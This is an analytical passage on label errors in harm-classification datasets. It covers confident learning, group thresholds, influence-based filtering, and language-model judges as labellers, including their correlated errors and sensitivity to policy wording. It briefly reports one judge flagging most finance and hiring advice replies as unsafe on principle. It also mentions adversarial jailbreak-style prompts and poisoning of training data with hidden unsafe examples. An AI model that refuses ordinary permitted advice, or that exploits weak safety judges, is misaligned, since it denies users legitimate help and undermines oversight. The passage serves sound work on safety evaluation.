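The team then counts how many messages with each given label probably belong to each class. A message counts as likely harmful if its probability of being harmful reaches the threshold for "harmful", and likewise for "safe". If it reaches both thresholds, it goes to the more probable class, and if it reaches neither, the count leaves it out. Suppose a dataset has 700 messages labelled safe and 300 labelled harmful:

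| | Likely safe | Likely harmful | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled safe** | 570 | 30 | 100 |
| **Labelled harmful** | 50 | 200 | 50 |

Scaling each row up to its full total of 700 or 300 messages gives an estimate of 35 harmful messages labelled safe and 60 safe messages labelled harmful. The team can delete the 80 messages in the two mismatched cells, or the 95 from the scaled estimate, starting with those whose labels the model rates least likely to be correct. It then retrains the classifier on the remaining messages, weighting each class to match its estimated true share. The estimated harmful share is 27.5%, down from 30% in the original labels.

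Harmful messages are usually a minority of the data, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that models tend to be underconfident about minority classes. A detector that doesn't account for this can flag correct "harmful" labels as mistakes and make the final classifier more lenient. Setting a separate threshold for each class helps prevent this.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on image datasets where the wrong labels were known. On average, 85% of the labels the method flagged were wrong, and its estimated error rate was 93% of the true rate. But it flagged 4.6% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, when nobody had added any errors. A team that flags 4 or 5% of its labels as errors may therefore have found very few real errors.

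### When annotators share a mistake

Confident learning assumes that label noise depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, every harmful message has the same chance of being wrongly labeled "safe", whatever it says and whoever it is about. Northcutt and colleagues consider this reasonable for many datasets, since people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that researchers often make such assumptions because they understand little about how annotation errors arise.

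Harm labels often break this assumption. In ModelCitizens, outsiders tended to overlook harm in posts about Asian people and to see too much of it in posts about Black people. Suppose 100 posts attack a group in coded language, and annotators who don't know the code label 95 of them safe. A well-calibrated classifier that learns to recognise these posts will give each one a 95% chance of being safe. If the threshold for "safe" is 0.90, confident learning deletes the five posts labelled harmful, the only ones labelled correctly, and keeps the other 95.

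RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents sorted by type, had a similar problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that its labeling errors were frequent and consistent, because nobody had defined the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learned the mistaken convention and was highly confident in the wrong labels. The audit concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. A harm policy that doesn't specify whether users may quote slurs leaves a similar boundary undefined.

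An older experiment on dialect shows which labels such a model trusts. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used 86,000 tweets that annotators had labelled for toxicity without seeing who wrote them. They kept a third of the training data at a time, selected by how confident a model had been in each given label during training. The "easy" third had labels that the model consistently found likely, and the "hard" third had labels that it found unlikely. They then measured how often a new classifier wrongly flagged non-toxic tweets in African American English:

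| Training data | Correlation between dialect and "toxic" label | False alarms on African American English |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.41 | 16.8% |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% |
| Easy third | 0.53 | 19.5% |
| Hard third | 0.29 | 13.7% |

The labels with the highest model confidence also linked the dialect most strongly to toxicity. An error detector that keeps such labels and deletes those with low confidence could therefore strengthen the bias. However, keeping only a third of the data is a much bigger change than deleting a few per cent, and the 19.5% figure varied considerably between training runs. Even the classifier trained on the hard third still flagged Black authors almost twice as often as white authors when tested on tweets from people who had reported their own race.

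### A separate threshold for each group

One response is to look for errors within each group separately. Suppose a post about older people is labelled "harmful", but the model gives it a 0.75 probability of being safe. Posts labelled safe average 0.70 across the whole dataset, so a threshold set at that average marks the "harmful" label as an error. But posts about older people that are labelled safe average 0.80. The post falls below that group's threshold, so the label stays.

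A pooled threshold can also miss errors. Suppose the model underestimates how likely tweets in African American English are to be safe, so that those labelled safe get an average safety probability of only 0.55. A friendly greeting in the dialect that an annotator wrongly labelled harmful might score 0.60. The pooled threshold of 0.70 would leave the wrong label in place, while a group threshold of 0.55 would flag it.

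Group-specific thresholds come from Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*. Their method also trains a separate classifier for each group, so in practice the post's score of 0.75 would change along with the threshold. They first tested it on 10,000 artificial cases, 30% of them in a smaller group. In the smaller group, 40% of true positives were labeled negative and 5% of true negatives were labeled positive. In the larger group, 20% of true negatives were labeled positive and 5% of true positives were labeled negative.

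For the smaller group, ordinary confident learning left a higher rate of missed positives than deleting cases at random. It also deleted many of the group's correct positive labels. If "positive" meant "harmful", it would have removed accurate reports of harm from a group whose harm the annotators already overlooked. The group-specific version did much better, but the test favoured it because the two groups needed almost entirely different classifiers.

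Li and colleagues then tried both methods on real posts about young adults and older people. The group-specific version found more posts wrongly labelled "hate speech", and about the same share of its deletions were correct. For both groups, it also left fewer hateful posts labelled harmless. They report these results in charts without exact figures, and the test didn't cover dialect.

Li and colleagues decided which labels were wrong by comparing the answers to a single question about hate speech with a score built from eight questions, such as whether a post humiliates people or incites violence. This score is probably a better measure than one question. But the team that created it had first removed inconsistent raters, so the standard for finding errors already depended on a quality filter.

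Separate thresholds also need reliable group labels and enough posts in each group. They don't help when most labels for a kind of post are wrong, as with the coded attacks, because a classifier trained only on that group would learn the same mistake.

Later methods handle groups differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, point out that a model may have low confidence in a correct label because it has seen few examples from that group. They train a separate model on each of two groups, run both on all the data, and delete a label if either model marks it as an error. If the groups use language differently, a model trained on one group's posts might mark correct labels on the other group's reclaimed slurs as errors.

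*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses confident learning to estimate the frequency and direction of label errors in each group. Reducing the resulting disparities requires correctly identifying which group has the cleaner labels. When the labels concern harm, this means deciding whose labels to trust.

### What a search of safety datasets found

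Zhu and colleagues searched 11 datasets for label errors: the seven categories of Civil Comments, two datasets from Peking University, and two from Anthropic. Their program turns each text into a vector and finds the texts most similar to it. They assume that these close neighbours share a true label, and use the rate at which the given labels disagree to estimate how many are wrong. The program flagged between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels in each dataset, with an average of 6.2%.

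The two highest rates, 15.1% and 12.4%, were for Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming data. Zhu and colleagues had created many of those labels when they converted the data. In the harmlessness data, they labelled the conversation that crowdworkers preferred in each pair as harmless and the other as harmful, so one label was wrong whenever both conversations were harmful. In the red-teaming data, they split long conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation, so an innocent opening exchange could be labelled harmful. Without these two datasets, the average rate is 4.5%.

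For Civil Comments, Zhu and colleagues had their own annotators recheck 1,000 comments whose toxicity labels the program wanted to change:

| Program's new label | Annotators said toxic | Annotators said non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (903) | 342 | 561 |
| Non-toxic (97) | 24 | 73 |

The annotators agreed with only 415 of the 1,000 changes. They supported three quarters of the changes to "non-toxic" but 38% of the changes to "toxic", which were far more common. About 14% of the original labels were "toxic", and the program's changes would raise that share to roughly 18%. A classifier trained on the changed labels would probably be stricter, even though the written policy stayed the same.

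The annotators also checked 1,000 comments that the program had not flagged and disagreed with 189 of the original labels. Zhu and colleagues report that the program flagged 69% of the errors their annotators found, but half the comments in that sample were flagged, compared with fewer than 5% in the full dataset. If the flagged and unflagged comments in the sample are each representative, the annotators would dispute about a fifth of all the labels, and the program would flag only a tenth of those. So much disagreement suggests that the annotators had a different idea of toxicity from the original crowd.

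Classifiers mostly scored better after training on the changed labels. For BERT, a small language model, accuracy on one of the Peking University datasets rose from 88.4% to 92.1%. But the program had also changed some of the test labels, and on test items whose labels it had left alone, accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.1%. Gains were larger for rare categories. Again on test items with unchanged labels, BERT's F1 for severe toxicity rose from 8 to 27 out of 100, so it had barely learned to recognise the category from the original labels.

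F1 can improve even when most of the changes are wrong. On the 1,000 rechecked comments, the original labels matched the annotators' 585 times and the new ones only 415 times. Yet the F1 of the new labels is 0.54, against 0.10 for the originals, because F1 doesn't count comments correctly labelled non-toxic. The new labels caught nearly all the comments that the annotators considered toxic, but they also marked as toxic 561 comments that the annotators considered non-toxic. A team that judged the clean-up by F1 alone would conclude that it had greatly improved the labels.

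The program is more useful for choosing which comments people should reread. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it could save about 90% of the work of finding mislabelled toxic comments, assuming these make up 3% of the dataset. The recheck suggests a smaller benefit for finding errors of any kind. Annotators disputed 41.5% of the flagged labels and about 20% of labels overall, so reading flagged comments first would save roughly half the work.

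### Which standard makes a label wrong

Harvey and colleagues call a label an error only if the annotator didn't follow the instructions. Confident learning and the nearest-neighbour method can't check this because they don't use the instructions. They test how well a label fits the other labels.

A question about a slur in an old letter is likely to have neighbours that use the same slur as abuse. If most of those are labelled "harmful", the nearest-neighbour method will treat a "safe" label on the question as a mistake, even though the people who wrote the policy might have wanted exactly that label.

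The cut-off between classes can also lead the program to report a label as an error, even if no annotator made a mistake. Civil Comments records the share of annotators who called each comment toxic, and Zhu and colleagues labelled a comment toxic if the share reached 30%. A comment that 29% of annotators called toxic was therefore labelled non-toxic, and the program could report that label as an error. A cut-off of 25% would have labelled the same comment toxic.

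Some of the errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, also came from the categories. Confident learning estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". The annotators weren't exactly wrong, because a missile is a kind of projectile. The count matrix exposed this overlap between the categories, which a team would miss if it simply deleted the pictures.

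Many disputed labels aren't errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and the study attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. An error detector receives only the final label, so it can't separate those errors from the other disagreements.

### Deleting examples that don't help

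Another approach asks whether an example helps the classifier, and doesn't try to establish whether its label is right. Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if a training example were missing, without the cost of retraining the model each time, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, used a simple version to build a guard model for videos:

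influence(i, j) = gradient of the loss on training video i · gradient of the loss on validation video j

A gradient shows how changing the model's parameters would alter its error on one video. If the gradients for a training video and a validation video point the same way, their product is positive, and learning from the training video should also improve the prediction on the validation video. The team kept a training video only if its average influence was positive on validation videos of the same category and not negative on the validation set as a whole.

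Nahin and colleagues started with the public part of SafeWatch, a large dataset labelled mostly by an automated pipeline, and deleted about 60% of it, leaving 48,000 videos. They chose which videos to keep using a validation set of 644 videos, only 30 of which showed illegal activities. This filter can delete a correctly labelled video that looks unlike anything in the validation set. They accept that it may have discarded some correct labels, and say their main aim was to reduce noise overall.

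The filter raised the finished system's average accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7%. A random selection with the same size and mix of categories scored 3.7 points lower than the filtered data, so the choice of videos mattered. Two graduate students also labelled 100 of the remaining videos, and their labels agreed closely with the existing ones (kappa of about 0.86). But nobody checked a sample of the deleted videos, so it isn't clear how many had wrong labels.

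The filter removed 79.7% of the violent videos, 57.2% of the safe ones and 26.8% of those showing illegal activities. If removal within each category had been random, these rates would raise the threshold for choosing "violent" over "safe" from 50% to about 68% and lower the threshold for choosing "illegal" over "safe" from 50% to about 37%.

The test results don't show a clear shift of this kind. The system recognised 65.7% of the violent videos among AI-generated ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised 84.1%. On real videos, the system recognised 93.8% and GPT-5.4 recognised 86.8%. The two systems differ in many other ways, so a better test would compare versions of the same system with and without the filter, category by category.

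Using influence scores is better justified when people have already identified what they want to remove. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) considers an attacker who hides a few unsafe examples in otherwise harmless training data. The method ranks the training data by its influence on known unsafe samples and removes the highest-ranked examples. In one setting of *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, removing the 30 highest-ranked examples made a retrained model safer than removing 30 chosen by the guard model WildGuard.

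### Corrections that restore the policy

Some labels in safety datasets are wrong under any reasonable reading of the policy. One conversation in the Peking University data is labeled "unsafe" although the chatbot only tells a user that there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined some of its guard model's apparent mistakes on five benchmarks and found that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Some prompts marked safe asked about lethal methods or discussed secretly poisoning someone. Leaving such labels in place would also change what a classifier counts as harm.

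Some teams relabel the data with a stronger "teacher" model. *Protect* (2025) did this because many publicly available safety labels relied on keywords. Other teams use human annotators. In *Paved with True Intents*, annotators relabelled difficult prompts from the public dataset WildGuardMix and matched the original label 72.5% of the time. Neither method proves that the new label is right, so the standard used for relabelling matters.

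Zhou and colleagues explicitly assumed that a tweet in African American English should have the same toxicity label as a version of it in white-aligned English. They had the language model GPT-3 rewrite the tweets, and changed a "toxic" label to "non-toxic" if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in the dialect. Many of the original labels seem to have been reactions to casual swearing.

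False alarms on the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, lower than with any of the filters. F1 fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels came from the same annotators as the original training labels, so dropping those annotators' bias lowered the score. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average. The researchers still advised against using the method in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English and the model could add toxic language. They recommended recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

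A safer routine is to have the program flag labels for review and let people who know the policy decide each case, much as Schouten and colleagues had annotators recheck disputed answers. For each change, the reviewer can record which sentence of the policy the old label contradicted. If the label doesn't contradict any sentence, the reviewer can leave it alone.

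## Labelling and filtering with language-model judges

Rechecking labels by hand is slow, so many teams now use a language-model judge, a language model prompted or trained to decide whether content is harmful. The judge's prompt may differ from the policy that human annotators received. A team can therefore change what its classifier learns by editing the prompt, without changing the policy.

### First labeller, tie-breaker and gatekeeper

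A judge can assign the first label when an item has none. *GLiGuard* used GPT-4.1 to add harm categories to a public dataset that had only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. GPT-4.1 assigned each unsafe item one of 14 categories. Safe items automatically got the category "benign" without GPT-4.1 reading them, so it could not catch any harmful items mislabelled as safe.

*DT-Guard* (2026) collected 1.9 million samples from sources with different labelling rules, used a language model to relabel them all, and kept those whose new and old labels matched. For the rest, it collected three more verdicts from the model GLM-5.1 and settled the label by voting and expert checks. Running one model several times averages out its random variation but not its fixed tendencies. If a model marks a certain message harmful 90% of the time, a majority vote of three runs will mark it harmful about 97% of the time.

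A judge used as a filter deletes items when its label conflicts with the existing one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) relabelled public safety data with a model and removed some of the samples whose label flipped between safe and unsafe, about 10% of the data.

The details of a filtering or labelling rule can make a classifier stricter or more lenient. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), several models vote on each item. The team deletes an item labelled safe only if the models disagree with the label with high confidence, but deletes an item labelled unsafe whenever the models find no harm, however unsure they are. Harmful examples are therefore easier to lose than safe ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a lenient rule, which marks the point where a reply becomes unsafe only if two separate model checks agree.

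Some teams let a judge overwrite labels instead of deleting items. The teacher model in *Protect* changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from "failed" to "passed". The developers call these changes corrected false positives, which is true only if the teacher's definition of harm is right.

### Why filtered data agrees with its gatekeeper

Take one kind of message, and let p be the share of its existing labels that are "harmful". Let q be the share of these messages that the judge marks harmful, and assume that the judge's verdict doesn't depend on the existing label. A gatekeeper keeps an item only if the label and the verdict match, so the harmful share among the remaining items is

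pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

In a set of 100 questions about slurs in old letters, 40 might be labelled harmful and 60 safe. If the filter keeps only the labels its judge agrees with, a judge that marks 90% of such questions harmful keeps 36 harmful labels and 6 safe ones, raising the harmful share from 40% to 86%. A judge that marks only 10% of them harmful keeps 4 harmful labels and 54 safe ones, and the share falls to 7%. A classifier trained on the first set would learn to block these questions and one trained on the second would learn to allow them, even though the original human labels were the same.

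Either way, the remaining labels agree with the judge 100% of the time, because the filter deleted every item where they disagreed. This figure doesn't measure whether the labels are right. Filtering the test set with the same judge will also raise the classifier's test score.

A judge used as a filter does remove real errors from plain cases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plainly harmful messages have the wrong label and the judge is right 98% of the time. The filter deletes 49 of the wrong labels and 19 of the 950 correct ones, leaving one error. But the number of deleted items doesn't show whether they were mistakes on plain messages or minority views on disputed ones.

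### Panels that share mistakes

Teams often use several judges in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes, which works only if the judges make different ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the overlap with a standard formula:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is roughly the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For ten judges, n_eff falls from ten when their errors are uncorrelated to one when their errors are identical.

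One of the tests used 300 pairs of chatbot replies from a Peking University safety dataset. Three high-end judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose the reference answer 71% of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.60, so together they were equivalent to only 1.37 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding eight more judges, five of them small open models, made the panel equivalent to 3.11 independent judges, but its majority vote was still right only 71.3% of the time.

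A panel's unanimous vote is a less reliable filter when the judges share errors. If three judges each erred 29% of the time independently, all three would wrongly reject a correct label about 2% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.60, that figure would be about 17% under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated votes. A team that deletes labels only when all three judges object may think it is being cautious and still lose many correct labels.

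Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. When three strong judges all reject a person's answer, the person may be wrong, but the calculation still counts an error for each judge. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels on another dataset barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. Wrong reference labels would probably matter more for judges that are usually right.

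Results from outside safety are similar. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and all nine models were wrong on 51 questions. Its unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time. Across this dataset and two similar ones, the panel beat its best member on only one, by 0.2 points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets.

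However, a team can't pick the best judge without trusted labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend building a small trusted set and using it to estimate each judge's accuracy, find mistakes the judges share and choose a voting rule.

### Rewording a policy without changing it

A judge reads its policy each time it assesses an item, so its verdict should depend on the policy's meaning, not its wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this on records of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The judge received a record and a safety policy, and marked the agent's conduct safe or unsafe.

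The records came from two public benchmarks. One, ASSEBench, has two human labels for each record, made under a strict standard and a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called a record ambiguous if these labels differed and clear if they matched, and sampled 150 of each.

The team rewrote the policy in three ways that kept its meaning. One changed the sentence structure. Another swapped in words of equal force, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The last moved exceptions from the rules they qualify to a section at the front. Three people checked that each rewrite kept the scope, exceptions, default decision and threshold, among other things, and the team used only rewrites that all three accepted.

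Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and measured the share of paired runs that disagreed, which they call jitter. They subtracted it from the share of verdicts that flipped after a rewrite:

excess flip rate = flip rate after a rewrite − jitter

They also compared a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Verdicts should change under the lenient policy, almost always from unsafe to safe.

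| Judge | Jitter | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that flipped from jitter. Changing only the sentence structure produced one higher excess, 10.4%, for Gemini. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model than the other four, had no excess flips.

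Changing the policy from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts. All but one of the 516 flips went from unsafe to safe, so the judges do follow the policy's threshold. The flip rate is probably high partly because of the sample, since ambiguous cases make up only about 10% of ASSEBench. Even so, a team that softens the tone of its judge's prompt could relabel a large part of its data.

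Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. Their figures don't support this for the strict-to-lenient change, which flipped at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites. The conclusion holds better for small edits. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" is a real change, yet for all four smaller judges it had less effect than moving the exceptions. A team that sees a few per cent of verdicts change after editing its prompt can't tell from that number alone whether it has changed the policy.

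### Flips on clear cases and the Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it happened on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite, and 18% to 43% of the flips by the four smaller judges were unreasonable. They treat these figures as an upper bound because moving an exception may make it more prominent. Without the rewrites that moved an exception, the range is 15% to 34%.

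In one case, an agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request, but the judge marked the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy. After a rewrite moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy, the judge correctly marked the refusal safe, although the change had no bearing on whether it was.

GPT-5.6-sol's flips were no more frequent than its jitter, and 31% of them were unreasonable, which is roughly what chance would produce. Half the ASSEBench sample was clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite in the main experiment kept the meaning, so random flips would be unreasonable 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6). The 31% is therefore weak evidence that this judge is sensitive to wording. Clear records alone give better evidence about the smaller judges, since all four still had excess flips of about 3% to 7% on them.

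The Policy Invariance Score (PIS) combines the three tests:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))

E is the excess flip rate over all equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction, and U is the share of all flips that are unreasonable. A perfect judge scores 1. Weng and colleagues treat scores of at least 0.8 as robust and scores below 0.4 as unreliable.

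| Judge | E | D | U | PIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 0.99 | 18% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0% | 1.00 | 31% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 1.00 | 31% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 1.00 | 43% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6–26.6% | 1.00 | 29% | 0.03–0.41 |

Gemini has a range because many of its answers were malformed, and its score depends on whether those count as flips.

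The score depends mostly on U, which accounts for about 90% of DeepSeek's deduction and all of GPT-5.6-sol's. This is why GPT-5.6-sol scores lower than GPT-5.4-mini despite having no excess flips. The separate components are more useful than the total, and Weng and colleagues publish them so that others can choose different weights. They say the weights they chose reflect their view of which failures matter most.

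A judge's results also apply only to the policy used in the test. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a differently structured policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate to the largest. Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy, which have no bearing on safety, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, though jitter would have caused some of these flips anyway.

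Different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different records. A mixed panel might therefore reduce the effects of wording, though it does little about errors its members share. Weng and colleagues leave for future work the related idea of polling one judge with several equivalent versions of the policy.

### Violence, financial advice and hate speech

Agreement between judges depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o-mini's replies to two groups of requests. The first group contained 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The second contained 56 requests concerning overt harms such as violence and crime. They also translated everything into five other languages.

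They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.61 across the six languages when the judges labelled whether replies to the overtly harmful requests were safe. It was slightly below zero in every language for the advice and decisions, although the judges' raw labels matched about 75% of the time.

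Much of the disagreement over advice seems to come from one judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the replies unsafe, and its stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. If the other five judges agreed on 98% of replies and Haiku rejected 70%, average raw agreement would be about 75%, close to the real figure. Haiku may not be wrong, since the team had no reference labels and the study therefore measures consistency, not accuracy. A policy should specify whether a chatbot may estimate someone's credit score. If it doesn't, the choice of judge will determine whether such replies pass the filter.

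Replies to overtly harmful requests were also easier to judge. GPT-4o-mini refused most of those requests or gave standard disclaimers, and a refusal is easy to recognise as safe. The replies about finance or visas contained real answers, and a judge had to detect what was missing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it was better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. It marked one English reply safe even though the reply lacked a warning, but marked the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking one.

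Judges can also disagree about more familiar harms. Oesterling and colleagues had five models relabel replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of samples, even when both came from the same family. Oesterling and colleagues point out that, at that rate, relabelling the dataset could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. The dataset comes without detailed guidelines, so the models may have been applying different definitions of harm. The models were also small or fairly old, and newer ones might agree more.

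Comparing a judge's labels with human labels can show which way the judge is biased. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study of hate speech written by language models. GPT-5-mini's labels matched the human labels on 86.4% of the roughly 7,800 texts in the original dataset, and on 87.6% of a new sample of 900 texts that the researchers checked by hand.

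In the original data, GPT-5-mini marked 748 texts as hate that people had not, and did not mark 270 that people had. Using its labels would raise the share of texts labelled as hate from about 46% to 52%, and a classifier trained on them would probably be stricter than one trained on the human labels. The judge's F1 also varied with the group a text was about, from 0.754 for Asian people and 0.761 for Black people to 0.959 for Christians. The overall match of 86.4% does not show these differences, just as average flag rates do not show how guard models treat different identities.

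Becker and colleagues accept some noise so they can label far more data than they could by hand. This works well when errors are random, because they tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but labelling more data doesn't correct errors that mostly go in one direction.

### WildGuardMix, from model labels to human ones

Several judges shaped the WildGuardMix dataset. *WildGuard* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to train and test a guard model, also called WildGuard. The dataset has about 87,000 training items and a separate test set of 1,725 prompts with replies.

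Language models wrote most of the prompts. The team asked for either a harmful prompt or a benign one, so each prompt started with an intended label. The team made some benign prompts resemble harmful ones, to teach the classifier not to react to alarming words alone. It also turned many of the prompts into adversarial versions, which disguise the request with tactics from real attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards. It then had various models write replies, telling them either to comply or to refuse.

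Next, GPT-4 labelled the prompts and replies, and the team recategorised items that didn't match their intended label. To check these labels, the team had people label 500 items. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 92% of prompt labels and 95% of refusal labels, but only 82% of labels for harmful replies. People also often disagreed with each other about harmful replies, with a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.50 in the test set.

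Another 1,888 prompts came from real conversations, and OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, labelled them. In tests by Han and colleagues, it had an F1 of only 25 out of 100 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts, so some of the 944 prompts it labelled benign were probably harmful by the dataset's own standard. Even so, WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points without the prompts from real conversations.

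The team took more care with the test set. Three people labelled each item, the majority vote became the label, and the team dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 on the test set and reread the items on which it differed from the human label. This is a good way to catch mistakes without deleting anything. But any correction can only move a label towards GPT-4's verdict, because the team didn't reread the items on which GPT-4 and the annotators agreed, including any that both got wrong. The final labels may therefore slightly favour GPT-4 and any guard model trained on GPT-4's labels.

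*WildGuard* acknowledges that its harm categories are one choice among several, and that guard models may score lower on its test because they define harm differently. Later users can easily lose track of where the labels came from. *GLiGuard* describes *WildGuard*'s training labels as "human-annotated", although most came from GPT-4, the Moderation API or what the *WildGuard* team had asked a model to write.

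In October 2025, six university students relabelled some of the hardest training prompts for AIMS, the dataset in *Paved with True Intents*. To find those prompts, the AIMS team trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the WildGuardMix training data and ran them on the rest. They kept prompts whose average predicted chance of being harmful was between 35% and 65%. About 70% of these were adversarial. Without seeing the original labels, the students wrote a sentence about what the user wanted, then graded the prompt as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful.

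After the team merged the four grades into safe and harmful, 15.2% of prompts had changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, while the other 72.5% kept their original label. The share of harmful prompts therefore rose by only about 3 percentage points, so a team that monitored only its class balance would hardly notice that more than a quarter of the labels had changed.

The students often disagreed with each other as well as with the original labels, so we can't conclude that 27.5% of the original labels were errors. Their kappa of 0.55 on the merged labels implies that two students agreed about 78% of the time, if safe and harmful labels were about equally common. The students therefore agreed with each other only a little more often than they agreed with the original labels.

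When students disagreed, they usually chose adjacent grades. This suggests that they rarely saw a prompt in opposite ways, and the AIMS team takes it as support for merging the grades. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are also adjacent, and merging puts one under safe and the other under harmful. A gatekeeper would then treat a small difference in confidence between two students as a conflict.

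To find out whether the new labels were better for training, the AIMS team trained the same model on the same prompts twice, changing only the labels. The mean F1 was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the students' labels. Adding the students' descriptions of what users wanted raised it to 0.822. The gain of 0.011 from the labels alone is small and could be partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval for the team's best model extends about 0.012 either side of its score. Still, the students' labels did at least as well as the original ones on a set of prompts from which a gatekeeper would have deleted every mismatch.

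### When a judge is worth using

The most obvious argument for judges is that they cost less than people. Becker and colleagues spent $15 to have a judge label more than 16,000 texts, or about a tenth of a cent each. Zhu and colleagues' estimate for having people recheck Civil Comments works out at about 10 cents per judgement. People are also much slower. The AIMS students spent a median of 57 seconds on each prompt, and at that speed, labelling the WildGuardMix training set once would take nearly 1,400 hours. A small team may have to choose between a judge's labels and a dataset too small to cover most kinds of harm.

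Judges can also be more consistent than people. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models disagreed with each other less than human annotators did on safety tasks. In Weng and colleagues' tests, judges changed their verdict on an identical prompt 0.7% to 6.8% of the time. Bazaid and Zubiaga's careful annotators changed theirs on about 6.6% of repeated comments, though the tasks were very different. A team can also save a judge's exact prompt and run it again a year later, but can't recover how a crowdworker understood the instructions. However, a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, and one that misinterprets a policy will repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

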